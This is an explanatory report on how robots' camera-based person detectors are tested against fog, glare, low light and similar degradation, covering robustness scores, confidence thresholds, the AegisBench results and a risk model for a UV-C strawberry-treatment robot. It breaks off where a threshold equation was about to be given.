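# Virtual adversarial testing of robots' person detectors: robustness scores, thresholds and agreement with physical tests

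## What a robot's person detector must do, and how a virtual test probes it

Virtual adversarial testing checks whether a robot's camera software still finds people when the image is degraded. Testers take recorded or simulated camera images, add fog, blur, noise, an obstruction or a printed pattern, and count how often the software still marks the people. They combine the counts into a single number, the robustness score, and compare it with a minimum they set beforehand.

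The software under test is a person detector, usually a neural network, that marks each person in an image with a box and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that factories want such detectors because light barriers and safety cages protect workers but restrict production, and robots beside people often run much slower than they could. A camera system that can tell a person from a passing transport cart would let a robot arm keep working until somebody comes near. However, the detector then becomes part of a safety function, meaning a machine function whose failure raises the risk of injury.

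### From the camera frame to the stop command

Kurzidem's team, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, set up such a system in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. Three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm and record colour and depth. A neural network searches each frame for people and driverless carts, and draws a box around each one it finds. A conventional motion-detection program runs alongside as a fallback for people whom the network misses. The arm stops if the combined output indicates a person, and carries on if it indicates only a cart. *PROTECT*, the institute's description of the project, adds three zones. The arm runs at full speed in one, slows when a person enters the next, and stops when a person is in the third.

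Safety engineers split a function like this into detection, evaluation and reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) does so for a humanoid robot behind a light curtain, where a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal and a wireless message brings the robot to a balanced standstill. Using a camera changes the detection part considerably, because a person detector produces a confidence value instead of a signal that a light beam is broken or unbroken. Somebody has to choose how high that value must be to count as a person.

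The machine keeps moving while all of this happens. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) gives a stopping distance of 22 m for an automated car travelling at 30 km/h on a surface with poor grip. That includes about 12 m for braking and 4 m for 0.4 seconds of processing, with the rest allowing for the length of the car and a margin. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 m, it is too late to be of much use.

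A missed person is more dangerous than a false alarm. A false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily, but after a miss the arm keeps moving towards a person, and the evaluation and reaction parts can't correct the error because no signal reaches them. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) placed simulated stationary robots in public video of pedestrians and applied a rule that a robot must stop when someone is within half a metre. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other. With the most accurate of three methods for locating people, the system failed to stop in 56.7% of the dangerous cases in the first scene. Cases where the software had no position for the person accounted for 33.0 percentage points of this, and wrong positions for 23.7. In the other scene the failure rate was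 77.5%, of which 64.2 points came from missing positions.

These percentages don't carry over to a real robot, since the cameras looked down from above and the network had no training for that view. One of the side findings probably does carry over: misses made unnecessary stops slightly rarer, because a person whom the detector doesn't report can't trigger one. A low false-alarm count is therefore weak evidence of a good detector. (Nor are false alarms free. A robot that stops for everything never misses anyone and never does any work.)

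How much a missed detection matters also depends on what else protects people. In the park trials of *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a cleaning robot's camera detected most test objects but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera had no safety rating, so its collision avoidance counted as an ordinary feature, and the bumper provided the safety function.

### Boxes, misses and the confidence threshold

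To count misses, testers need images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes. They then measure how well the detector's box b fits the correct box g with the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / area(b ∪ g)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and ground-truth boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as a match. Recall is the share of people present whom the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 − recall.

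Suppose a person's correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the person counts as found. If the detector's box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.43 and the person counts as missed.

Suppose the images show ten people and eight of them get a well-fitting box, six with a confidence of 0.9 and two with 0.3. The confidence threshold is the value above which a box counts as a detection. At a threshold of 0.25, the recall is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 doubles the miss rate to 0.4, though the network hasn't changed. A higher threshold can still be useful because it also removes false detections, such as a coat on a hook marked as a person with a confidence of 0.4.

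On real street images, the confidence threshold can greatly affect how many pedestrians a detector misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on a dataset with almost 195,000 labelled pedestrians. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 7% to 61% for ALFNet and from 1% to 11% for Cascade R-CNN. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a miss rate reported without its threshold. When the tester chooses the threshold also matters. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, sets it on clean images and keeps it for all degraded ones, because a deployed system must use a single value chosen before the mission.

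Counting boxes measures safety only indirectly. A badly placed box would trigger the stop in the Munich laboratory just as well as a perfect one, but a rule based on distance needs an accurate position. The count also gives a distant person in a crowd the same weight as someone right in front of the machine. Feifel and colleagues show that the most common way of selecting people for pedestrian detection benchmarks, by their visibility and height in the image, can leave out some of those in the most danger.

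Kurzidem and colleagues tested an industrial system's person detector on a deliberately hard test set. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, a miss rate of 0.25. Their target, taken from machine-safety standards, was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They point out that if the system combines nine consecutive frames, the chance of missing a person in all nine is 0.25⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the target.

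This calculation offers little reassurance. It requires the nine misses to be statistically independent, as the team stresses, but a worker bending down to tie a shoe looks almost the same nine frames later. The result is also a probability per person per group of nine frames, whereas the target is a rate per hour. At an assumed ten frames a second, there are 4,000 such groups in an hour. With a person in view throughout, that makes about 0.016 expected failures per hour, more than a thousand times the target, even if the misses are independent. The person may also be moving during those nine frames, and would cover about 1.4 m at the team's assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

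### Natural degradation, worst cases and attacks

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a draft international standard defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so testers have to choose some perturbations, which are controlled changes to the image or the simulated scene. How they choose them determines what the result means.

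Natural degradation is unintended damage to an image from weather, light, dirt and wear. Testers usually apply it at fixed strengths, such as five densities of fog, and report the miss rate at each. These miss rates can be used to estimate performance in the field only if the mix of conditions tested resembles the mix found there.

An adversarial search looks for the worst case instead. A program varies the perturbation within stated limits, keeps the changes that make the system do worse, and continues until the system fails or the budget runs out. The method works on whole workplaces as well as single images. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) puts virtual people into a simulated robot workplace and searches for sequences of events that end in danger. The method is attractive because it saves time by concentrating on critical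 situations. *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022) describes this as a common belief about adversarial testing in general. But a failure found this way shows only that a dangerous condition exists within the limits, and the share of failed runs does not estimate how often the robot would fail at work.

A deliberate attack requires someone to try to make the detector fail, for instance by displaying a printed pattern, so weather statistics can't help estimate how likely it is. The relevant factors are what the attacker knows and can do. The usual terms for these come from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards institute NIST. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises it. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system, while one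 with black-box access has only limited access, such as the ability to submit images and observe the output.

Wang and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks from unintended corruption of the data. A search for the worst combination of fog and low sun fits neither category well, because nobody causes the fog on purpose, but a program selects it to make the detector fail. The three are worth separating because a detector can do well on average in fog and still do badly in the worst case, and neither result shows whether a printed pattern will hide someone.

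### Two meanings of "certify"

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a successful attack at some strength gives an upper bound on the network's robustness, and formal verification, a mathematical proof about the network, gives a lower bound. Up to that lower bound, no perturbation of the stated type changes the network's answer. Statistical verification gives a weaker result, about the probability of a wrong answer.

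Researchers often call a guarantee of this sort a certificate. *CertVLA* (2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A run counts as certified only if the robot completes its task and every query to the model passes a consistency test. The guarantee covers only visual corruption within a stated bound. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives two reasons why such guarantees are hard to get for robots. Small errors add up from step to step, so a certificate has to cover the whole movement rather than one frame, and the robot has no time for long computations.

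In machine safety, certifying a product means deciding, through a conformity assessment, that it meets stated requirements. An independent body sometimes does the assessment. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a safety monitor whose neural network uses 3D sensor data to estimate how much of the zones around a workstation is occupied. If occupancy exceeds 0.1%, the robot stops or slows to 70% of normal speed, depending on the zone. The monitor intervened repeatedly in a factory as workers came to load and unload material, but its developers still call it a research prototype because certification would require more rigorous validation against industrial safety standards.

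Neither kind of certificate implies the other. A proof about small changes to pixels gives no evidence of how the detector performs with a dirty lens, and an assessor can approve a product without any proof about its network.

### From a score to evidence

A virtual test can support a conformity decision only if each of its steps is sound. Testers start with the operating domain, which is the places, weather, light and speeds for which the manufacturer declares the robot fit, and choose perturbations that belong to it. They then run the detector and compute the robustness score. In the example with ten people, suppose that fog reduces the number found from six to three. A simple score would be the ratio, 0.5. Testers compare the score with the robustness threshold, the lowest score they accept as a pass, which is unrelated to the confidence threshold for single boxes. If they require 0.8,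 the detector fails. This simple score can mislead, because a detector that finds only three people in clear weather and the same three in fog gets a perfect 1.0.

Next, testers repeat some of the conditions physically, using the real sensor or robot and real people or dummies. They then check congruence, which is whether the virtual and physical results agree under the same conditions. If the system fails the virtual test but passes the physical one, the virtual test was too harsh and the developer may have wasted some work. A false pass, where the system passes the virtual test but fails the physical one, is the dangerous kind of disagreement.

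In a virtual test, testers can alter recorded images and examine the detector alone, or they can simulate the whole robot, so that a wrong output changes what the camera records next. *PEM* (2023) proposes a shortcut for automated vehicles, which is to replace the sensor and the detector with a statistical model of their errors and observe how the simulated vehicle reacts.

Going straight to tests with real people would be dangerous, and there are too many conditions to cover. Under the University of Lincoln's *HRI Off line Detection and Tracking Test Procedure v1.1* (2025), a robot system must pass a test on recorded images before it may go on to tests with human participants. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists what can degrade a vehicle's camera, from misaligned lenses and ageing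 electronics to scratches, low light and malicious attacks. Even with only two or three states per factor, its five groups of factors give 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible situations. That is 252 if testers take each group separately, and about 80 million if any situation in one group can coincide with any in the others. Each situation would need repeated trials, because it takes many trials to show that a miss rate is low.

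Virtual tests can cover far more than physical tests, but they can underestimate or overestimate failures. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale self-driving car with a faithful digital copy, using three lane-keeping networks and 642 simulations with corrupted or adversarial images. Image corruptions caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial attacks succeeded much more easily in simulation, and the failures didn't correlate with those of the real car. The cars' paths differed significantly between simulation and reality even though their steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, so checking only individual outputs would have missed the problem.

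The team could still halve the number of physical tests by using the networks' uncertainty in simulation to choose which ones to run. But their car followed a lane on an empty track and had no people to detect. The simulator's errors might well be in the opposite direction for a person detector faced with fog or a printed pattern.

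## Scoring person detectors on degraded aerial images

To compute a robustness score, testers measure a detector's recall under each condition and then reduce the resulting table to a single number. *AegisBench* is a good case for studying both steps because it publishes the whole table and argues against reducing it. Its method carries over to a robot arm or a delivery robot, but its figures don't, because the people in its drone images are small and seen from above.

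The developers complain that the standard images for this task show calm, clear daylight, while rescue teams launch drones after floods, during wildfires and at night. They therefore degraded the daylight images.

### The images, the detectors and the damage

One dataset, HERIDAL, has 101 test photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude. They contain 337 people in total and measure 4,000 by 3,000 pixels each. The other, SARD, has 862 test frames from lower-altitude drone videos of actors playing injured or lost people. These frames contain 1,097 people in total and measure only 640 by 640 pixels each.

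Of the three detectors, Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one. YOLOv11 does both in a single pass, and RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The developers trained each detector further on clean images from both datasets.

Nine perturbations at three strengths, plus the clean images, make 28 conditions. With three detectors and two datasets, that gives 168 results. The table below shows the range of recall across the three detectors at the most severe strength.

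| Perturbation | Strength, mildest to severest | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Sun glare on water | 1% to 19% of pixels saturated | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Muddy water | 15% to 48% mud colour blended in | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
| Standing water | 8% to 39% of the image covered | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
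| Smoke | 70% to 25% of light gets through | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelit haze | 85% to 58% of light gets through | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
| Dust | 65% to 24% of light gets through | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 120 to 800 streaks per megapixel | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
| Motion blur | 0.9% to 2.5% of the longer image side | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
| Low light | 33% to 4.5% of the light remains | 0.000 | 0.000 |

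The low-light results are the most striking. At the most severe setting, which the developers describe as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness, no detector finds anyone in either dataset. They retrained YOLOv11 twice on SARD with different random seeds, and it scored zero both times. At the mildest setting on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN finds 45% of the people, while RT-DETR finds none in the same images. So the people are still visible in the images at that level, and the difference comes from the detector.

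The developers also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from another drone dataset, where it found 2 of 759 people. This agrees with the synthetic result, but it is weaker support than it seems because the night images show artificially lit city scenes, which look nothing like the training images, and nobody has run the detector on the same scenes by day.

Rain and blur give very different results on the two datasets, which the developers attribute to their own settings rather than to altitude. Most people are of similar size in pixels in both datasets, but the severest blur is 100 pixels long on a HERIDAL photograph, longer than most of the people, and only 16 on a SARD frame. A recall figure for rain or blur therefore means little without the size of the image and of the people in it, and a buyer can't apply it to a robot with a different camera.

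When YOLOv11 loses a person in a degraded SARD image, it usually draws no box at all. When it finds the same person in both the clean and the degraded image, the two boxes overlap well, with an average IoU of at least 0.78 in every condition that leaves any such pairs to compare. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports the same pattern for detectors that look for drones, whose remaining boxes fit about equally well at all ten fog levels even as recall collapses. An operator might notice a box in the wrong place, but a frame without boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone. The developers suggest measuring the ambient light on board and warning the operator when it is too low. A ground robot could stop instead.

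Glare harms detection differently, by adding false alarms. At the highest severity on SARD, it raises Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, so that only about half of its detections are correct. A score based on recall alone would not reflect these errors.

### What the scoring rules prevent

The developers choose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and then keep it fixed, so that retuning for smoke cannot make a detector look more robust. The thresholds range from 0.30 for YOLOv11 on SARD to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN on HERIDAL. A confidence of 0.9 evidently means something different in each of the three networks, so a common threshold would have been unfair.

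A frozen threshold can also make a failure look worse than it is, because the detector may still mark the person with a confidence just below the threshold. The benchmark therefore also reports mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and mAP summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. It can't be noticeably higher than the best recall the detector reaches at any threshold, which makes it a useful check. In the severest low light, mAP is 0.010 or less for every detector, so a lower threshold would not recover the missed people.

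In muddy water, YOLOv11 would find more people at a lower threshold. At the most severe strength, its recall on SARD is 0.191 but its mAP is 0.408, so at some lower threshold it must find roughly 40% of the people or more, with more false alarms. The benchmark picks the threshold that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which weights misses and false alarms equally. A robot's developer, for whom a miss is far worse, would probably choose a lower threshold and get different scores.

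The same evaluation program scores all three detectors. It goes through the boxes in order of confidence and matches each to a person if the IoU is at least 0.5, with at most one box per person. Detector software usually comes with its own evaluation code, and small differences in the matching rules can be mistaken for differences between detectors.

Finally, the benchmark reports degradation relative to each detector's own clean result:

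relative drop = (clean recall − degraded recall) / clean recall

YOLOv11's recall on SARD falls from 0.891 to 0.391 in the most severe smoke, a relative drop of 0.56. Dividing the drop by the starting recall keeps a difficult dataset from distorting the comparison, because a detector that starts at 0.75 can lose less recall than one that starts at 0.89.

Dividing degraded recall by clean recall gives a higher score to a detector that misses more people on clean images, if degraded recall is the same. A detector that finds the same three people in clear weather and in fog gets a perfect score, however many others it misses. On HERIDAL, the published recall values averaged over the 27 degraded conditions are nearly equal, at 0.376 for Faster R-CNN and 0.375 for YOLOv11. Faster R-CNN keeps 50% of its clean recall and YOLOv11 keeps 49%, because Faster R-CNN finds fewer people on clean images.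 That gap is too small to matter here, but a larger difference in clean recall could change which detector a buyer chooses, so relative scores should be reported with clean recall.

### Four ways to get one number

Let r be the share of its clean recall that a detector keeps in a condition, or 1 minus the relative drop. The simplest score is the unweighted mean of r over all conditions. *MSC-Bench* (2025), which tests multi-sensor driving systems, computes a similar score. It averages accuracy over three strengths of each perturbation, divides by the clean accuracy, and then averages over the types of perturbation.

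A second option is to weight each condition by how often it occurs, and a third is to use only the lowest r. In an example with invented figures, two detectors each find 90% of people in clean images, and a robot works in three conditions.

| | Share of hours | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 80% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Low sun | 15% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Dusk | 5% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Plain mean** | | 0.683 | **0.750** |
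| **Weighted mean** | | **0.905** | 0.830 |
| **Worst condition** | | 0.20 | **0.60** |

The weighted mean for detector A is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.905, which is higher than B's, although A is lower on the other two scores. If A's value at dusk were 0.45 instead of 0.20, its plain mean would rise to 0.767 and B would be ahead only on the worst-condition score.

The weighted mean works well for estimating how many people the robot will miss over a year, provided that people are present equally often in all conditions. It is too lenient as a safety test, because a robot that works 2,000 hours a year spends 100 of them at dusk, when detector A finds 18% of people.

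One remedy is to weight conditions by harm as well as frequency. *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (2024) proposes a method for industrial testers. The method generates test images in the proportions in which the conditions occur, so an ordinary average over the images already weights each condition by its frequency. It also gives each condition a significance, the product of exposure, likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the paper's example, a traffic camera blurs the image because its shutter is too slow. The severity is 5 because the failure could lead to accidents, but an exposure of 1 and a likelihood of 2 reduce the significance to 10 out of a possible 125.

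The method grew out of earlier work by the same group. In *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System*, Wozniak, Segura Rueda and colleagues (2022) compared an industrial detector with reference models on altered images and found that the metrics needed improvement.

The choice of score makes a difference on real data too. Computed from the published recall values, the plain mean on SARD is 0.65 for Faster R-CNN, 0.61 for YOLOv11 and 0.59 for RT-DETR. For a rescue team that flies only in rain, smoke and wind, with equal weights for rain, smoke and motion blur, YOLOv11 leads Faster R-CNN by 0.80 to 0.76. (Some caution is in order. In the mildest low light, the three training runs of YOLOv11 had recalls between 0.184 and 0.234, so a gap of a few points may be down to luck in training.)

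Work on models that process sensor readings instead of images suggests the same. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) found that the model that did best under one kind of sensor failure could be among the worst affected under another. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) ranks models by their worst fault scenario and compares that ranking with one based on the average.

A safety function is better judged by its score in the worst condition, because good detection in drizzle does not protect a person who walks in front of the robot at dusk. However, all three detectors in *AegisBench* score exactly zero on this measure, because the list of conditions includes a light level at which none of them works. The score therefore can't be used to compare them, and it would be just as low for a robot that never leaves a lit hall. It is useful only after the manufacturer has declared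 an operating domain and testers have removed the conditions outside it. The score required to pass must be decided separately.

### The smallest perturbation that causes a miss

All three scores use fixed degradation strengths. At a setting of 33% of the light, a detector that works down to 25% gets the same result as one that works down to 10%. The alternative is to increase the degradation until the detector fails and record the strength at which that happens.

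Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measure robustness with mathematical proof. They allow every pixel to change by up to ε, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. For each image, they look for the critical ε, the largest value at which no permitted change can make the network give a wrong answer. They test values between 0.001 and 0.399 with a verifier, a program that proves or refutes that the network's answer stays correct for a given ε. The search divides the remaining range into halves or thirds at each step. The result is a robustness distribution, with one critical ε per image.

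The distribution gives more information than any single score. At a strength of ε = 0.012, a common choice in the field, one of their networks is provably safe on 100% of the images it classifies correctly and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first is safe on 49% and the second on 66%. If a tester had fixed the strength in advance, that choice would have determined which network was judged more robust.

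*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) used such a fixed limit for traffic signs. Its robustness score is the share of correctly recognised images that are still recognised correctly after every tested change of one kind, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. This corresponds to the value of a robustness distribution at a single point, but is based on tests rather than proof.

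Bosman and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from twelve small networks that classify handwritten digits. With the setting they recommend, one image took about 12 queries to the verifier and 3.5 hours of processor time on average. For some networks that classify small photographs or traffic signs, so many queries ran out of time or memory that the distributions of robustness values were unreliable. Person detectors are larger still. An arbitrary change to every pixel is also a poor model of fog or a dirty lens. The robustness values followed a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks but mostly did not for networks trained to resist attacks, so testers can't assume that distribution.

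Without the proof, the idea works for detectors too. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, added seven kinds of weather and lighting to 100 road and everyday images, in steps of 2.5% from nothing to the maximum. For each image they recorded the first strength at which the detector's output changed, and they averaged these values:

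average first failure = (1/n) × Σ (lowest strength at which the output for image i changes)

Over all seven conditions, Faster R-CNN scored 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The team's tests covered 57,400 altered images and took 11 hours in total on a desktop computer. Testing in steps is fast, but it can miss a failure between two steps, or one that a slightly different fog pattern would have caused.

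Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the average degradation strength at which a detector fails as its operating limit. For Faster R-CNN in fog, this average is 70%, so they consider it dangerous to rely on the detector above that strength. This limit is much too high for a safety function, because the detector fails on some images well below the average, and the robot could hit the people it misses. The spread is large, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog. A safer limit would be the strength at which the detector loses the first 1% of people, but with 100 images, a single image would determine that limit.

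Their measure has other gaps for this purpose. It considers only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector can lose everyone else in the scene without this counting as a failure. It also compares the detector's output with its own output on the clean image, so a person missed in both images doesn't count as a failure either. A fog strength of 70% doesn't yet correspond to any visibility in metres, and whether simulated fog resembles real fog is a separate question.

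All four detectors lost confidence sharply at the first 2.5% of snow, then partly recovered as the snow got heavier. A quick search that starts in the middle of the range could land in the recovery and miss an earlier failure. Pettersen and Zhu therefore tested the strengths one by one rather than assume that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one.

### Drawing up the list of perturbations

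Each of these scores depends on someone's list of ways an image can degrade. *AegisBench* bases its list on the effects that four kinds of disaster have on an image. Shahbeigi and colleagues, at the University of York and two other universities, start from the camera. They sort an existing catalogue of thirty noise factors, which engineers compiled from practical experience and expert advice, by origin: manufacture, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle.

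The next step is to determine whether each factor changes the brightness or colour of pixels, shifts their position, or does both. Factors that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames are excluded, because the images the network still receives are normal. This omission is questionable for a moving robot. If the camera freezes for a second, a walking person can get well over a metre closer before the detector receives a new image.

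Experts then define the states of each remaining factor and note which factors tend to occur together. For the six factors under use, the resulting rules only reduce the number of combinations from 144 to 108. The proposal is a position paper, and the expert consultation it describes is an illustration that has not yet taken place. Defining the states is also hard. For example, the paper classes a lens scratch as "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, but the test is supposed to find out whether it does. The scratch's width in millimetres would be a better starting point.

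Each combination becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, when a vehicle is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position under all the listed conditions. A mean score can't show that the detector meets this requirement under every condition, so a tester has to look at the worst one.

A score does not show which factors were left out of the test. A missing factor has zero weight in a mean and counts as passed in a worst-condition score. If *AegisBench* had left out low light, YOLOv11's plain mean on SARD would rise from 0.61 to 0.68 and its worst condition from 0 to 0.07, with the same detector and images. Faster R-CNN's worst condition would rise to 0.18, and it would look like the clear winner even though no detector had been tested in low light.

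The two lists also have little in common. The York table's 22 factors include contaminants and electromagnetic interference, but not rain, fog or snow. *AegisBench* includes rain and several hazes, but no dirty or scratched lens. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that their catalogue lacks corner cases such as reflections that produce ghost objects. Its entry for malicious attacks has only the states "true" and "false", which is far too coarse to describe an attack such as a printed pattern that hides a person.

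Even a complete list of single factors would leave out their combinations. *AegisBench* applies one perturbation at a time, although a flood at night involves several. In tests by Berghoff and colleagues, one traffic sign classifier had a robustness score of 94.7% for shifted images and 93.0% for rescaled ones, but 85.5% when both changes were allowed together. The York grids combine factors within a group but not across groups, so they never test a scratched lens in low light.

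Developers who know the list of degraded conditions can train for them. The *AegisBench* team trained its detectors further on images with the two milder levels of low light. At the severest level, which was not in the training images, recall on SARD rose from zero to 0.19 for YOLOv11, 0.12 for Faster R-CNN and 0.06 for RT-DETR. Over the 24 other degraded conditions, Faster R-CNN's recall improved by 0.037 on average, while RT-DETR's fell by 0.043. Pettersen and Zhu found similarly mixed results in detectors for a racing car. Extra training on synthetic weather raised the average first failure from 83.9% to as much as 89.6%, but in snow it fell from 72.4% to 69.7% at best.

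On the 300 real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people instead of 2.

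## Setting the threshold for a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light

The pass mark for a safety function's robustness score should be based on the harm that can result when the detector misses a person. A robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light is a good example for working out a pass mark, because the range of its hazard can be given in metres and researchers have modelled how people walk into that range.

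The robot is the Thorvald II, a platform with four steerable wheels made by the Norwegian company Saga Robotics. One version carries lamps that emit UV-C, a short-wave ultraviolet light that controls powdery mildew without fungicides. It straddles the strawberry tables inside plastic tunnels and treats the plants at night, about once a week. Between 2020 and 2022, the MeSAPro project at L-CAS, the University of Lincoln's robotics centre, worked on a safety system for Thorvald robots, which farms were already using commercially.

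### The lamp and the seven-metre rule

The dose doesn't harm the plants, but UV-C can injure human skin and eyes. *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (Guevara, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) puts the safe distance at 7 m. The robot has to stop the treatment when it detects anyone closer than that, and it has to detect people further away so that its lights and loudspeaker can warn them in time. The lamp can be switched off instantly, so the margin beyond 7 m only has to cover the detector's delay. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so a detector with a half-second delay must be able to detect a person at 7.8 m.

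When the same robot carries trays of fruit, it only has to stop for people within 1.2 m. It can ignore a picker in the next row because it has no room to move sideways inside the tunnel, whereas ultraviolet light reaches that row. The same detector can therefore be good enough for carrying trays but not for ultraviolet treatment, so a threshold has to specify the task and the distance.

The robot's last safeguards are a bumper that stops it on contact and emergency stop buttons. The bumper doesn't protect people from the ultraviolet light, which can harm them before they touch the robot, so that protection has to come from the warnings and the detector.

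The MeSAPro team worries most about encounters at the end of a row. The robot moves sideways to reach the next row, and it can't see where it is going because of where its sensors are mounted. If a worker approaches from the side then, the robot may detect the person only within 3.6 m and switch off the lamps too late. The project's hazard analysis rates this failure's severity as critical and its occurrence as probable.

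### Three state machines and a model checker

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculated the risk of this encounter for different detectors and different kinds of people. They model the person, the robot and the detector each as a state machine, with a list of states and probabilities of moving between them. The machines can change state only on the ticks of a shared clock.

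The person starts out of range and can enter a green zone (more than 7 m from the robot), a yellow zone (3 to 7 m) and a red zone (under 3 m). The robot alternates between driving along a row and changing rows, and spends ten times as long driving along rows as changing them. It pauses if the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone. The detector starts with nobody detected and has a set probability of detecting a person in each of those two zones.

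PRISM, a program known as a probabilistic model checker, combines the three machines and works through every state they can reach together. Instead of running random simulations and counting injuries, it calculates the probability from the model. Adam and colleagues gave it this query:

P = ? [ F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ]

F stands for "finally". The answer is the probability that at tick t a person is within 3 m of a robot that is changing rows and has not paused. Adam and colleagues count every such case as an injury.

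In this model, a warning works by making people less likely to come closer to the robot. A less aware person enters the green, yellow and red zones with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and an aware person with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The chance of walking straight into the red zone is therefore 0.245 for the less aware person and 0.075 for the aware one. A warning that made less aware people behave like aware ones would prevent about two thirds of their walks into the red zone, but it would not stop a determined person, who always takes the next step towards the robot.

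A better detector has a larger effect. Without a detector, the probability of injury exceeds 0.1. An ordinary detector, which finds 40% of people in the green zone and 70% in the yellow, cuts the risk by a factor of about 10. One that finds 99% in both zones cuts it by a factor of about 100. Adam and colleagues equate these factors with safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the lowest two of the four levels that functional safety standards use to specify how much a safety function must reduce risk. They conclude that awareness alone can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

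The accuracies are assumptions that nobody measured on a robot. The risk reductions also depend heavily on timing. If the good detector had one independent chance to detect a person in each zone, it would miss only 0.01 × 0.01 of the people, which would cut the risk by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. The model's factor is presumably smaller because a person in the model can move on before the detector and the robot have reacted. Since the model counts time in abstract ticks, the comparison between detectors is more useful than the absolute probabilities.

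A bigger problem is that the sources disagree about the distance at which harm begins. Adam and colleagues put it at 3 m, citing the MeSAPro hazard analysis, while Guevara and colleagues, who come largely from the MeSAPro team, put it at 7 m. If 7 m is right, a person in the yellow zone is already exposed, and the ordinary detector can prevent this only by detecting people in the green zone, where it finds 40% of them. Guevara and colleagues call such an exposure a virtual injury, which becomes real only if the person stays long enough. Still, a tester should use 7 m unless measurements of the lamp justify a shorter distance.

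Guevara and colleagues also used PRISM, but with a larger model that included the robot's alerts, tracking, gesture recognition and contact sensors. They varied how often each part fails and found that, in some scenarios, a robot that perceives people reliably can still harm untrained people. This is compatible with the other study, because in its model people can't get hurt once the robot has paused. The finding does mean that a threshold for the detector has to take account of everything else meant to protect people, and whether it works.

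### From tolerable harm to a tolerable miss rate

PRISM starts from a detector's accuracy and calculates a risk. To set a threshold, a manufacturer has to go the other way and start from the harm it is prepared to accept. The simplest version needs one equation:

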